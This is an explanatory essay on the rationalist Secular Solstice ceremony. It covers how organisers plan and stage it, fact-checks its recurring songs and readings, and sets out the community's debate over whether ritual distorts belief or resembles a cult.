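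Arnold also learned from the Seder what to avoid. Its guests drink wine throughout and get jollier, but he needed people to be sober by the grim part, so he served dinner first, separately from the singing. For the rest, he used things the group already liked, such as dark chocolate, Monty Python, and "Still Alive", a song from a video game. He theorized that unfamiliar situations put people on edge because they might be dangerous, and that repeated customs make them feel safe. He admitted that this was a just-so story, but the advice to include familiar things is sound even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong.

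The solstice itself was a late addition, as was Stonehenge, which he read about in the last few weeks of preparation. He thought research mattered because words like "light" and "death" have been used so often that they mean little without a particular story behind them, and because an audience of rationalists would notice any mistakes.

People can manage one difficult song but not thirty in a row, so Arnold limited himself to two or three hard songs and two or three of medium difficulty, and kept the rest deliberately plain. He cut good lines from songs he liked to save the audience's patience for other parts of the ceremony. A song for a crowd also needs a refrain that people can rejoin when they get lost, and words obvious enough to sing correctly without paying attention.

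A ritual is hard to test because a song feels different midway through a long candlelit evening, and a full rehearsal would make the real thing feel stale. He recorded himself singing, which exposed problems that weeks of practice had not. He also tried out songs karaoke-style at a meetup, but he did not test the lights.

His plan changed from Lovecraft carols to a serious ceremony, and then to something in between. At one point he cut all the Lovecraft, then put some back. He advised organisers to step back now and then, check the goal again, and drop anything that doesn't help the whole, however fond of it they are.

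### What went wrong in 2011

Arnold kept more Lovecraft than the evening needed because he liked it. He had allowed the first five songs to be weak because people would still be getting used to singing. After three weeks of reading about the cruelty of the universe, he could no longer tell what was moving, so he cut the first half of an important reading and spoiled some of its effect.

The ending had bigger problems. Several guests told Arnold that they had nearly cried during the dark part and that there weren't enough uplifting songs afterwards to help them recover. "Brighter Than Today", which had to make the mood hopeful again, was complicated to sing. Arnold couldn't decide whether to simplify it or let people learn it over the years, since he thought an easier song would lose some of its power. By 2022 most places had settled on a simpler version, but Boston kept the one from 2013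 because Kaufman found the simpler one repetitive.

The lights were harder to fix. There weren't enough of them, and people forgot to turn them off, but the main difficulty was that the audience had to read during a ceremony that needs darkness. Putting out a candle has little effect in a bright room, so each light should be one of the strongest still burning when it goes out. After a few of these steps, nobody can see the words. Arnold considered songs that need no text, but they tended to be loud and cheerful, while the growing darkness was supposed to make the mood grimmer. One reader suggested glow-in-the-dark ink. Another found that glowing paper would cost about four dollars a page, and thought a page would give off about as much light as a candle.

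The echo song in the later outline mostly solves this, because it is quiet and people have to remember only one line at a time. Putting out the lights a third at a time also helps, because each step is big enough to notice.

Arnold did not have the profound experience he had hoped for during the ceremony, although he had had it several times while planning. Instead he felt like a performer, and partly like a scientist watching an experiment. His guests wanted to repeat the ceremony. Many thought it was a good idea, done well, and that much more was possible, and he agreed.

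### A ceremony for thirty-five people

maia's 2022 ceremony near Washington shows how little an organiser needs. About 35 people came, and it cost around $550. maia and a co-organiser had expected to spend $700 and suggested a donation of $20 each, which would have covered that exactly. In the end guests paid for roughly 80 per cent of the cost, or about $12.50 each, and the two organisers paid the rest.

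maia's programmes usually have about twenty items, counting songs, speeches and other activities, each three to five minutes long. maia aims for 75 minutes and ends up closer to 90. A decent version could take as little as 45, but one that lasts more than two hours probably needs a toilet break, which is hard to place without interrupting the arc. Where sunset comes around half past four, maia likes to start at four and let the daylight fade by itself.

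Planning takes three or four months. The organiser finds a room, picks a theme, asks people to speak or play, and advertises at least a month ahead. To guess attendance in a city without a Solstice, maia multiplies the turnout at an ordinary meetup by two or three, because people make more effort for an annual event.

Music takes most of the preparation. In maia's rough formula, rehearsal time increases with the number of pieces and the polish you want, decreases with the musicians' skill, and rises with the square of the number of musicians. Four musicians would need four times as long as two of equal ability. This explains why maia advises groups without much musical talent to do without a band. They can sing to karaoke tracks or unaccompanied. Each song needs a leader to start the singing, but the leader doesn't have to sing better than anyone else.

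Kaufman's Boston ceremonies depend on a similar willingness to make mistakes. About 35 people came to his house in 2022 and sang ten songs, with an intermission after the fifth. They sang the darkest song unaccompanied. In 2023 about 45 people came, and Kaufman rehearsed only once with each singer or musician, so *Boston Solstice 2023 Retrospective* (2024) calls the event "pretty minimally-rehearsed".

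He makes up for this by changing the songs. "Level Up", by Vienna Teng, has seven beats to the bar, which is hard for a crowd to follow. Kaufman and a friend gave it a regular beat, cut words so that everyone would come in at the same time, and made the choruses more alike. Another approach is to write melodies that people can pick up immediately, as composers of modern church praise music do. Arnold's song "Already So" works this way. Kaufman thinks the method suits Solstice, but something about the style bothers him.

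Repeating songs from year to year also helps. "Somebody Will", a song about space travel, has always been too hard for the Boston group, but they get closer every year, even though some of the people change. This supports Arnold's hope in 2012 that an audience could grow into a difficult song. A group that replaces its whole programme every winter therefore gives up one of the easiest ways to sing better.

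### A year's work for one evening

Three people spent about a year preparing the Bay Area's 2019 ceremony. Nat Kozak and Chelsea Voss worked mostly on logistics, while mingyuan shaped the programme. She spent a full day listening to every song anyone had ever recommended for Solstice. She wanted the ceremony to be about taking responsibility for a broken world, but also about the fact that people can do their best and still fail.

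In June, three people sang and read the whole programme on her bedroom floor. Seven people tried a revised version in September, and rehearsals followed in December, including one at the planetarium they had hired. She cut several pieces a week before the performance. Later ceremonies needed just as much effort. In 2023, the choir's 22 members spent a total of about 640 hours in official practices and rehearsals.

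A bigger stage also created a conflict that small groups hardly have. Performers wanted interesting harmonies, while mingyuan wanted songs the audience could sing along to, and she later regretted some of the times she gave way. New York has often avoided such arguments by hiring professionals. mingyuan and maia both prefer community members, partly because people like watching their friends perform. A large audience also needs more explanation. mingyuan introduced the pieces herself so that she could explain why she had included each one and fill the time while performers changed places. In 2022, Scott Alexander similarly gave a short speech before almost every item.

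About 50 people answered her survey, which asked them to rate 28 pieces from "hated" to "love". These are the results for some of the main points in the arc.

| Point in the arc | Piece | Liked or loved it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening song | "The Circle" | 33 of 43 |
| Last speech before the darkness | "Eulogy" | 41 of 42 |
| Darkness | Two minutes of silence | 32 of 39 |
| First piece afterwards | Spoken call and response | 25 of 38 |
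| The turn | "Brighter Than Today" | 34 of 37 |
| Second-to-last song | "Singularity" | 40 of 43 |
| Last song | "Five Thousand Years" | 27 of 40 |

The Moment of Darkness did better than mingyuan's description of "mixed reviews" suggests, since only two people disliked or hated it. The four pieces between the silence and "Brighter Than Today" were weaker, and none pleased more than two-thirds of the people who rated it. Arnold's outline goes almost directly from the darkness to that song, which may be the better choice. But the ratings also depend on how well people performed. During "Endless Lights", one of the four, the musicians couldn't agree on the time signature, and the audience struggled to sing along.

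mingyuan was most critical of the ending. She cited the peak-end rule, a finding in psychology that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. "Five Thousand Years" lost the energy of the song before it, and she had to go on stage to tell people that the ceremony was over. She would now consider stopping at "Singularity".

### Children and people who need to leave

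Young children may not manage a long silence, and parts of the programme may not suit them. maia recommends paid childcare in a separate room and treats the cost as an event expense. In 2022 the venue was a religious building whose regular childcare provider already knew the rooms. maia's spouse brought their baby in for the cheerful songs at the end. At Kaufman's house in 2023, two toddlers had a room nearby, and their parents were especially careful during the dark part. Kaufman notes that what works depends a good deal on the children and their mood that evening.

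Adults may need to leave too. The 2019 ceremony was followed by a comic talk by Yudkowsky that touched on losing weight. mingyuan had moved it there so that anyone who found the subject painful could skip it. But people were still in their seats, leaving was awkward, and she didn't give them enough time. She apologised, and wrote that this had "significant negative consequences for some people". She proposed spoken warnings, longer pauses, and volunteers in the audience who would leave first so that others would feel able to follow.

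Warnings before the event, such as the mention of death in Boston's invitations, help people decide whether to come. *Boston Secular Solstice 2024* (2024) also asked everyone to arrive on time so that latecomers wouldn't disturb the serious parts.

One commenter on mingyuan's account thought that warnings weren't enough. The commenter argued that organisers who predictably upset some of their guests have a duty to help them recover, and should build this into the hopeful part of the ceremony. They wanted something more effective than the moment in a Catholic Mass when people shake hands with their neighbours, perhaps a structured activity to help people feel connected. Another commenter supported better care afterwards but opposed making the ceremony less dark, because that would attract a different and, eventually, probably smaller audience.

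They also disagreed about how many people the ceremony harms. The first commenter guessed about one in ten. The survey contained only one report of guests who had needed help, probably from the same commenter, so the figure rests on one person's experience. But someone who had a terrible evening may not want to fill in a form about it, so a small number of complaints doesn't show that few people were hurt.

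## What do the songs and readings say, and is it true?

Some songs and readings recur so often that regulars know them by heart. Six of them contain most of the ceremony's claims about the world.

### From sun myths to the Litany of Tarski

Alex Federici wrote "Bring the Light" in 2013 to open the ceremony. The singers address the sun as a character from several old myths, one that drives a chariot, eats the sky, or creates things by speaking. Near the end they describe it as a crucible of pressure and heat, which is a fair description of a star, whose own weight squeezes the hydrogen at its centre until it fuses into helium. According to Secular Solstice's *Bring the Light*, this line was surprisingly hard to write, because "fusion" sounded out of place beside the myths and a more poetic phrase might have hidden that the singers were now speaking literally.

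In the first version, Federici sang about the myths while everyone else kept answering with the title. People were so busy remembering their part that they missed the rest of the song. The organisers therefore decided to have the audience repeat each line in future.

The Litany of Tarski is a formula for wanting to believe the truth, whatever it turns out to be. LessWrong's *Litany of Tarski* traces the name to Alfred Tarski, who tried to define truth, and gives the example of a closed box. If the box contains a diamond, the speaker wants to believe that it does. If it doesn't, the speaker wants to believe that it doesn't. At Solstice, people usually recite the litany several times, beginning with something harmless, such as the sky being blue. They may work up to "We are all going to die", according to a page also titled *Litany of Tarski* in the organisers' archive of songs and speeches.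 They can also recite a version about whether reciting the litany helps. The archive recommends it as an antidote to Ben Newman's *Singing Up The Sun*, because that song has a line about having to believe, which "definitely isn't how we do things".

Using the litany for predictions is a problem because beliefs can affect what happens. A diamond stays in its box whatever anyone believes, but people who think a disaster is likely may work to prevent it. One organiser regretted using predictions for this reason, and would have kept to facts that don't depend on belief. A commenter pointed out that a statement whose truth depends on belief can still have a consistent answer. For example, a statement might be true if you think it less than 10 per cent likely and false otherwise. An estimate of 5 per cent would make it true, so the estimate would be too low, while an estimate of 20 per cent would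 make it false, so the estimate would be too high. The stable answer is about 10 per cent.

### A world without protection

Yudkowsky published the essay *Beyond the Reach of God* in October 2008. Organisers read a shortened version at the Moment of Darkness. In *The Meditation on Winter*, Arnold calls it one of the few speeches for that moment that can be reused in any year.

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembers believing in a God who allowed small misfortunes but would step in before anything became too terrible. In the essay, he asks readers to imagine a simulated universe such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. If God watches over everything, God would interfere with any computer running a world full of torture. But not even God can change what follows mathematically from a given starting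 pattern and the rules. Because the rules involve only neighbouring cells, if the patterns grew complicated enough to have minds, a tyrant among them could torture the innocent and die happy. Yudkowsky then asks whether this world resembles our own.

The essay is aimed at atheists as much as believers. Yudkowsky thinks that many people who have given up God still feel that certain things are not allowed to happen. They may trust democracy never to legalise torture, or technology never to do more harm than good. Yudkowsky once felt this way about human extinction. The essay suggests picturing at least one universe, governed by physical laws, in which the dreadful thing happens, and argues that anyone who can't do this isn't ready to discuss how likely it is.

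The thought experiment shows what an unprotected world would be like, so that readers can compare it with their own. It doesn't show that God does not exist, because God could exist and leave mathematics alone. Yudkowsky also argues that the Second World War depended largely on Hitler's personality, and therefore on the accident of Hitler's conception. Historians disagree about how much one man mattered, but Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing prevents so small an accident from having such large effects.

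### Fire, love and the stars

Kaufman notes in *Brighter Than Today Versions* (2023) that "Brighter Than Today", the song that brings back the light, is one of the few things Solstices in different cities share. Arnold says on Secular Solstice that he looked for a humanist anthem for years and found only songs that came close, so he wrote this one. In the first verse, a woman shivering on a winter night curses the sky, strikes a stone in anger and discovers fire. Her people tell her she isn't fit to control powers that belong to the gods, but she defies them and raises her torch. The later verses go through the wheel, the plough, science and medicine, and end with the hope of reaching the stars.

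An early draft of the song ended with the singers singing that tomorrow *will* be brighter. A reader objected that technical progress might just as well lead to extinction or mass poverty. Arnold replied that the lyrics meant only that a good future was possible. This was true of the chorus but not of the draft's last lines. In the lyrics Secular Solstice now prints, tomorrow "can" be brighter, and the singers end by asking people to make it so.

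Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008) is an imagined conversation about how evolution, which is mindless and cruel, produced creatures that can love. One speaker finds this marvellous, and the other explains how it happened. Mothers love children who share their genes. Friendship helped hunter-gatherers survive, and because people learned to spot false friends, being a true friend was an advantage. Natural selection built these feelings without giving anyone the goal of spreading genes, so people also adopt children and die for their friends. The first speaker still thinks it a remarkable coincidence that evolution arrived at the things that matter. The second replies that these things matter to us because evolution gave us minds that value them.

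The conversation ends with parents in the far future explaining to their children that love began with beings nobody designed, on a single planet called Earth. A version for reading aloud appeared on LessWrong on 2 December 2011, two weeks before the first Solstice.

The essay's general account of evolution is sound, but Yudkowsky overgeneralizes when he writes that flowers evolved to attract bees by imitating the bees' mating signals. Some orchids do this, but most flowers attract bees with colour, scent and food. The suggestion that people like flowers because flowers once marked fertile land is a guess. Neither point affects the argument about love.

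"Five Thousand Years" comes near the end of the evening. Its lyrics are mostly questions about what kind of future the singers want, and the possibilities include living forever and settling space. Stonehenge is roughly five thousand years old, so an audience that has heard about its builders finishes by looking equally far ahead.

### Death as an enemy

In all these texts, the universe has no plan for human beings. In *Why Solstice?*, a speech for Boston's ceremony, James Babcock calls it "unflinchingly neutral". Even a tribe that had stored enough food might die. If nobody is looking after humanity, people have to make the world better themselves, and the ceremony treats death as the main problem to work on.

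Smallpox is the favourite example, because people wiped it out. In the online ceremony described in Secular Solstice's *North America 2020* (2020), a reading about smallpox, "500 Million, But Not a Single One More", came between the minute of silence and "Brighter Than Today". At Berkeley in 2023, people sang a ballad about the end of smallpox, and a speaker who was expecting a child told the audience how childbirth had become safer.

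According to Jeffrey Heninger's *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice* (2024), the speaker said that one birth in 100 used to kill the mother and half of all children died before adulthood, while now one birth in 3,000 kills the mother and 4 per cent of children die before adulthood. Heninger is a Christian who goes to church every week, lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office. He went to Solstice after about five people told him they wanted to know what he would make of it. He took notes even in the dark and published two essays about the event in March 2024.

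The figures for the past are reasonable. The two modern figures seem to describe different populations, since 4 per cent is about right for the whole world, but one maternal death in 3,000 births is closer to the rate in the United States. The worldwide rate is still roughly one in 500. Heninger commented "Yay!" on the speech, and the improvement is still enormous.

The hope that nobody will have to die is much more ambitious. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky recommends cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in case a future civilisation can revive them. Nobody has yet revived anyone this way. One reader pointed out that if, as the essay argues, nothing guarantees a good outcome, whoever revives you might not be kind. Vaccines and handwashing show that people can prevent many deaths their ancestors accepted as natural. But they work against particular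 infections, so they are little evidence that anyone can stop ageing.

Some songs offer a different kind of comfort. "Songs Stay Sung", the turning point in 2023, takes hope from the idea that the past remains real, which would be a consolation even if nobody ever cured death. Heninger thought the song sounded like Spinoza's philosophy, in which every moment exists equally and a person merely travels through them, but other people he asked didn't hear that.

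### Orion, wells and winter food

In *Bold Orion*, by Leo Kretzner and Jon Bell, the constellation has watched the rise and fall of "kings and continents". Heninger liked the song, but his first essay on the ceremony, *Constellations are Younger than Continents* (2023), was a friendly correction explaining that Orion is too young for this to be possible. Continents take tens or hundreds of millions of years to change. Most constellations change within tens or hundreds of thousands of years, because they are patterns seen from Earth and their stars usually lie at very different distances and travel in different directions. Orion will last longer because many of its bright stars formed together, but that group is at most about 12 million years old, and most of its bright stars will burn out before they reach 20 million.

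He is right by a wide margin. One commenter tried to defend the line by reading it as a reference to the fortunes of continents, such as the rise of the Americas. Members of the choir preferred to find new words, and considered "glaciers", "pyramids" and "sovereigns". At the 2024 ceremony in Washington, DC, people sang "kings and commonwealths" instead. The organisers explained the change to them, and also that the song is set in early autumn, when Orion rises around midnight. The archive has a note about the new line, but the lyrics below it still include the old one.

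The correction prompted a complaint about "Time Wrote the Rocks", a song about geology and evolution in which people count countless aeons. The aeons can be counted, since geologists put the Earth's age at 4.54 billion years, give or take 50 million, and divide it into four eons. Another reader answered that rational ritual also requires "being willing to chill out about some things". That seems fair here, because nobody will leave with a false belief about the number of eons, whereas someone might come to think that Orion is older than Africa.

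In "Song of the Artesian Water", drillers go thousands of feet down, looking for water that will rise by its own pressure. They could reasonably expect to find it in much of eastern Australia, which lies above a vast artesian basin. Heninger at first thought the drilling was foolish, because such wells are usually shallow and need particular rock formations, but he changed his mind after learning that an Australian poet had written the words.

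The ceremony's oldest known factual mistake was about when people starved. Arnold's account of the first Solstice described midwinter as the time when people who hadn't prepared ran out of food and died. A reader replied that this happened around March, since December comes soon after the harvest. Arnold, who had already asked an anthropology student to look for serious errors, then made the sentence vaguer. In Babcock's speech and on the holiday's website, the food runs out "before spring returned". For many grain farmers the worst time came even later, in the weeks before the next harvest. Arnold still thought the darkest night was a suitable time to remember the fear, whenever people starved, and the symbolism still works after the correction.

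### A history with the costs left out

Heninger's more serious complaint is about "whig history", which treats the past as steady progress towards the author's own values. His main example is "The Circle", the opening song in 2023, in which moral concern spreads from family to neighbours, to all humanity, to animals and machines, and finally to the future. He objects that many societies never thought about morality this way. Concern for everyone belongs to a few traditions, such as Christianity and liberal democracy, and has grown mostly as those traditions spread. He adds that the song's circle doesn't grow in every direction, since it leaves out fetuses.

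He also argues that even if we could predict tomorrow's morality, we would have no duty to adopt it today. This is the stronger objection, because the case for animal welfare has to rest on what animals feel, whatever the historical trend. His historical evidence is more uneven. He suggests that concern for the distant future may be declining, and cites Abraham, who looked at the stars and imagined his descendants, as an early example of it. But Abraham was thinking of his own family, a narrower concern than the one in the song.

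Arnold had already criticised his own holiday in a similar way. In a speech at the 2015 New York ceremony, which Secular Solstice reprints, he admitted that the programme had made farming look entirely good. Farming fed more people and freed some of them to make tools or think, but it also fed soldiers and helped build empires. The average farmer worked longer hours than a hunter-gatherer, ate worse, was shorter, and caught diseases that spread in crowded homes shared with livestock. Skeletons from many early farming sites support the claim about health, though researchers disagree more about the working hours.

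Arnold was embarrassed less by the mistake than by having known about it for two years and done nothing. He hadn't acted because the songs about progress were so good and a more complicated story was hard to tell. He admitted that he still hadn't solved the problem. It remains in "Brighter Than Today", whose second verse goes from the plough straight to people with time to study mountains and atoms, without mentioning who did the extra work.

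### Religious people as the enemy

*General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger's broader essay from March 2024, accuses the programme of scattering small insults to religion among songs that don't need them. His clearest example is the scene in "Brighter Than Today" where people invoke the gods against the woman with the torch. The song is about technology relieving pain, which doesn't require a human villain. He also notes that the oldest archaeological evidence of controlled fire is much older than the oldest evidence of religion. This is correct, though beliefs leave fewer traces than hearths. Nobody knows how the first people to see a controlled fire reacted, so the religious objection was Arnold's choice.

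In the comments on his detailed notes, Heninger also objected that the verse mocks people who warn that a new technology is too powerful to control. Many in the Berkeley audience say the same about AI, and he doubted that they wanted to sing against that warning.

Some of his other examples are weaker. One talk in 2023 listed underrated reasons to be thankful, and Heninger took an item about the sun as a coded reference to dismantling it for raw materials. The list's author replied that this was not the intended meaning. Heninger had more reason to worry about "The Great Transhumanist Future", in which a coder takes the sun apart within twenty years using "some big old computer". He read the song as a call to speed up AI. Tchetchetkine, who had chosen the programme, strongly disagreed, arguing that a character in a song can want something the songwriter does not. Another audience member liked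 the rest of the evening but suggested singing about dismantling Alpha Centauri instead, so that people could go on living on Earth.

Tchetchetkine apologised for the barbs and called the complaint "fairly valid". She had tried to keep attacks on outsiders out of the programme, and a very secular friend had made the same objection to the fire verse. But she denied that everyone who sings at Solstice endorses every line. Many people contribute to the programme, songs have to rhyme, and she fully agreed only with the parts she had written herself. She had opened by telling the audience that the ceremony was a reflection and not a liturgy.

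Heninger answered that putting a belief on that stage still marks it as acceptable among rationalists, even if nobody has to share it. He thinks songs deserve as much scrutiny as speeches, because churchgoers will sing a doctrine they would argue with in a sermon. He did not sing much himself, because he preferred to pay attention to the words and dislikes singing things he disagrees with.

Other commenters argued about whether hostility to religion was a fault. One compared it to hostility to factory farming in a vegan group. Another replied that a physics journal can reject philosophy papers without insulting philosophers. Some rationalists, by contrast, find Solstice too religious. When the Berkeley event was smaller, organisers considered holding it in a beautiful church, but many people objected to the church's large, immovable cross.

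### Striving and acceptance

These details reflect a deeper disagreement about how people should respond to hardship. In the Christian story Heninger knows, hardship can make people humble and turn them towards God. He felt that at Solstice it led instead to pride, with humanity planning to solve every problem by its own efforts.

A former organiser of small Boston ceremonies replied that this was the purpose of the event. The commenter saw the central message of the Moment of Darkness as humanity's lack of "plot armour", the protection that keeps the hero of a story alive. Christianity, by contrast, reassures the dying patient and the AI researcher alike that everything will be all right in the end. On this view, more acceptance and less striving would undermine one of the Solstice's main reasons for existing.

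The reply is more accurate about the ceremony than about Christians. Heninger believes in God and still considers AI risk a real concern. He also knew he would not change the evening's story, and he was asking for less than the commenter thought. Most of the insults could be cut without weakening anyone's resolve to cure diseases.

The 2023 ceremony also touched on acceptance. A therapist who spoke about living with the fear of AI began with a nursery rhyme similar to the Serenity Prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change and the courage to change what one can. Heninger approved of the message, though he thought the grand plans for the future later replaced it.

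### Who gets to change a song?

Organisers have changed several songs besides "Bold Orion". "Time Wrote the Rocks" began as "God Wrote the Rocks", but many people disliked using God as a metaphor. Others think the new version spoils a song that was already closer to deism, belief in a creator who doesn't intervene, than to the Bible. One reader noticed that the new version's closing lines have humans writing the book of truth, and truth writing the world. This sounds as if people decide what is true, which is odd in a song about learning from rocks.

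Tchetchetkine made a smaller change to "What a Wonderful World" in 2023. In her version, today's babies *may*, rather than *will*, learn more than the singer ever knows. She got a lot of feedback about that one word. She considered the same change to "The Great Transhumanist Future", but its author, who writes as Alicorn, preferred to keep the promise that people *will* flourish.

People who know a song by heart notice when someone changes it, and organisers have little time for the resulting arguments. The creator of *ReSolsticed vol I*, an album of AI-generated remixes, jokes that everyone's favourite version of a Solstice song is the one from their first Solstice. Heninger offered to find writers who could make new lines rhyme and scan, if organisers might use them. Tchetchetkine welcomed suggestions but would not change the fire verse in "Brighter Than Today", because people are too attached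 to it. The archive's advice to anyone thinking of altering that song is "Meddle with it at your peril." One commenter thought that refusing to change a song because everyone likes it goes against the rationalist virtue of changing one's mind.

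## Should people who distrust religion design rituals at all?

Rationalists want their confidence in a belief to depend on the evidence for it. Ritual can strengthen a belief by other means, such as music, repetition, darkness and the company of friends, and these work about equally well on true and false beliefs. LessWrong defines rituals as symbolic actions and advises care because many of them affect how people think. In *Rational Ritual*, Arnold, writing as Raemon (2017), agrees that people have good reason to see ritual and rationality as opposites, but thinks thoughtful people needn't give up ritual.

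By Bayes's theorem, an experience is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will ever settle other planets, then spends a moving evening singing about it with fifty friends. The evening would have been just as moving if people were never going to settle other planets, so the estimate should still be 20 per cent the next morning. If it has risen to 30, the singing has distorted a belief. If the estimate hasn't changed but the person cares more about the outcome, that could be an improvement, because people often believe that something matters without feeling it. Supporters of Solstice hope that a ceremony can make people care more without distorting their beliefs.

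### What Arnold wanted from ritual

Arnold made his case in a long essay on the value and danger of ritual, which LessWrong dates to 30 December 2011, two weeks after the first ceremony. He began with the simplest argument, that ritual is fun. People evolved to enjoy singing and telling stories with their group. Some evolved urges are dangerous, but people can often satisfy them harmlessly. A man who wants to hit a rival tribesman with a rock and take his land can instead play a contact sport, where he knocks an opponent over and takes the ball.

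He also had a more serious purpose. Learning about rationality had made him better at working out what would do the most good, but he didn't feel the importance of the answers. One smiling orphan to whom he could hand a Christmas present moved him more than a million starving people did, and people in the distant future moved him even less. Several weeks of intense work on the ceremony changed this, and he wrote that he could finally give existential risk the weight it deserves. He hadn't committed himself to supporting the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called, but he felt he could now act if he learned more about how effective it was. He didn't think the ceremony had changed his guests in the same way.

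This benefit is plausible but hard to check in oneself, because someone who has just spent weeks making himself care about a risk is badly placed to judge whether he now cares the right amount.

Arnold admitted that the same force could do harm. People might use ritual to spread ideas that turn out to be wrong, or spend far more time on a true idea than it deserves. He worried about what LessWrong calls a happy death spiral, in which each good thing people hear about an idea makes them readier to believe the next. His example was "Singularity", a song about a future transformed by advanced technology. The chorus sounded silly when he sang it alone. At the ceremony everyone waved their arms and belted it out, and it felt good to belong to a group that took such an outlandish idea seriously. He found this "slightly terrifying", and one guest told him anonymously that it had felt like worship.

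He thought about cutting every song that depended on an uncertain idea. But a general cheer for science or humanism seemed to him a dull and inadequate response to death and extinction, so he left the problem open. He was more definite that the culture should not glorify any particular solution, and that ritual should not be the first thing newcomers to LessWrong see. After another article or two, he would move the planning to a separate mailing list. In 2016 he added that related organisations with more delicate reputations should have nothing to do with ritual.

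His best defence was that rationalists already talked about the singularity all year, on a forum with a constant stream of news about it, and that this alone would make the idea seem important. By comparison, he argued, a few evenings of singing "pales in significance". He added that anyone worried about the effect should already be on guard, and would need only a little more effort during the ceremony. He is probably right that ordinary conversation shapes beliefs more than one night of songs. But a song is harder to challenge than a conversation, because stopping it to ask for evidence would ruin it for everyone else.

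### The people who said "ick"

Some readers just recoiled. In 2011 one cringed at the idea of earnest rationalists inventing their own rituals, and wondered if the reaction came from a British horror of taking oneself too seriously. Arnold admitted that a small part of him cringed too, but he thought that part was silly.

After the second ceremony, a reader who had been to one or two New York meetups reported a strong feeling of "ick" and asked why people couldn't watch films or play party games instead. A supporter replied that sacredness is an ordinary human emotion that religion has claimed for itself, and that atheists who avoid it are letting religion do even more damage. This reply missed the complaint, because the reader knew the emotion well, most recently from watching Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos*, but hated having it in a crowd. The reader disliked spectator sports and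 protests for the same reason.

The reader also worried about social pressure. A group can decide each time whether to play board games, and people can sit out, but once a ceremony represents the group, staying away looks like a statement about whether one belongs. Even a silent grace before dinner seemed risky to the reader, who asked a guest who liked the custom whether it would be all right to do it alone while everyone else ate and talked. The guest sometimes did, but enjoyed it more when everyone joined in, and promised to be careful about pressure. They agreed that it was a matter of taste, though the reader still thought the consequences were potentially dangerous.

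Defenders pointed out that the organisers had clearly advertised a ritual and had set aside the following day for an ordinary meetup. A guest from Maryland added that many people had travelled to New York specifically for the ceremony, so it hadn't spoiled a gathering that would have happened anyway. Only two of LessWrong's top ten contributors had attended, and Yudkowsky wasn't one of them, so people who stayed away had done the same as most of the site's leading members. But another commenter warned that anyone who came only on the second day would feel lame, because the others had spent the previous day growing closer.

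Disliking ritual is a good reason to stay home, but it doesn't show that ritual harms anyone's thinking. The worry about pressure is more serious, particularly in a town with only one rationalist group. It is a reason to keep ordinary meetups free of ceremony, which most local groups can easily do.

The discussion changed what people thought of each other. The reader was astonished that so many rationalists wanted a ritual, and concluded that the community was less individualistic than it had seemed. The guest from Maryland eventually gave up on explanations such as group bonding, and admitted to liking rituals about as much as fantasy role-playing games, without being able to explain either preference. The reader loved those games, but could at least imagine someone finding them repellent.

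### Does singing together strengthen beliefs?

A reader of Arnold's first account asked what would happen if the community spent ten years singing a catchy song about one of its main ideas and then learned that the idea was wrong. Some people would surely want to keep the song for tradition's sake. Another reader had made the same point to Catholics before, and was unsettled not to have thought of it this time.

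One commenter agreed that the purpose of ritual is to reinforce what a group believes, and wanted to use it that way. The ceremony would include only settled truths and help people remember them. If one turned out to be false, the group would solemnly remove it. Rationalists could give in to their emotions during the ceremony and become level-headed again afterwards. A critic answered that people can be wrong about what is settled, and that rationalists should learn to resist the pull of ritual instead of trying to put it to good use. Arnold considered the ceremony valuable, but he also thought the commenter was overconfident. He did not believe that people would automatically become level-headed again when they left.

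The argument came back in 2012. A member of the Ohio group wanted the litanies as deep in her mind as possible, because agreeing with an idea often isn't enough to change one's habits. The reader who disliked ritual wanted them only as deep as their truth and usefulness justified. The guest from Maryland then distinguished brainwashing, which changes people's beliefs, from inspiration, which helps people live up to the beliefs they have. The guest suggested judging a ceremony by whether you would have approved of everything in it before you took part.

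That test would catch a ceremony that slipped in a belief its guests would have rejected, but not one that made them too sure of something they already believed. A devout Catholic would approve beforehand of everything in the Mass, and nobody in the discussion would have taken this as proof that the Mass doesn't affect people's judgement. Most people who come to Solstice already agree with much of the programme, so overconfidence is the more likely danger.

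Some scholars would question whether ritual works by planting beliefs. *Ritual and Its Consequences* (Seligman, Weller and colleagues, 2008) describes the world people create through ritual as "subjunctive", one possible alternative to the world as it is. Two people who shake hands after a quarrel, for example, act as if they were friends again, whatever each privately feels. The book also rejects the common view that traditional societies follow customs without question while modern individuals rationally choose their own.

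If this is right, people can take part in a ritual wholeheartedly without being converted to anything. But this only partly applies to Solstice, because Arnold started the holiday so that he could mean the words he sang, and many guests value it for the same reason. People who sing a carol as if it were true can ignore its theology, but guests who sing about the future of AI and mean it are making a claim, and they may find it harder to give up later.

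What people give up to take part could add to this. In a 2018 discussion, Arnold suggested that rituals have more effect when people sacrifice more for them. A whole evening at a friend's birthday brings people closer than five minutes of cake at the office. A reader thought the talking and laughing probably explained most of the difference, which seems right for birthdays. At Solstice, though, people also sit through frightening stories in the dark, and Arnold thought that enduring something hard can show people what they themselves care about. Enduring something for an idea may also make people more attached to it, whether or not it is true.

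The objection about belief still stands. Neither side had measured anyone's beliefs before and after a ceremony, so both could only guess at the size of its effect. Arnold's comparison with a year of conversation suggests the effect is fairly small for most people.

### Does it look like a cult?

The commenters often argued at once about whether a group looks like a cult and whether its members talk each other into nonsense. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because a group can look like a cult and still think clearly.

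Many people thought Solstice looked bad. One reader said in 2011 that most of the evening resembled a university graduation, but that the readings from Lovecraft and the Sequences set off alarms "like a foghorn". A year later, someone who promoted rationality training to outsiders reported that posts like Arnold's gave many of them a bad impression of LessWrong. Another long-time reader vowed never to send anyone a link to the site.

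Arnold expected to lose some people this way, but he thought the loss was acceptable because others would come for the songs and stories. Some of his experiences were encouraging. New York members often assured newcomers that they were totally not a cult, and the newcomers laughed, perhaps nervously, and kept coming. When he told colleagues about the ceremony, the ones he considered most likely to enjoy the community asked questions and decided it was "actually kinda cool". But he was hearing mostly from people who had stayed to talk to him, and not from anyone who read about the candles and closed the page.

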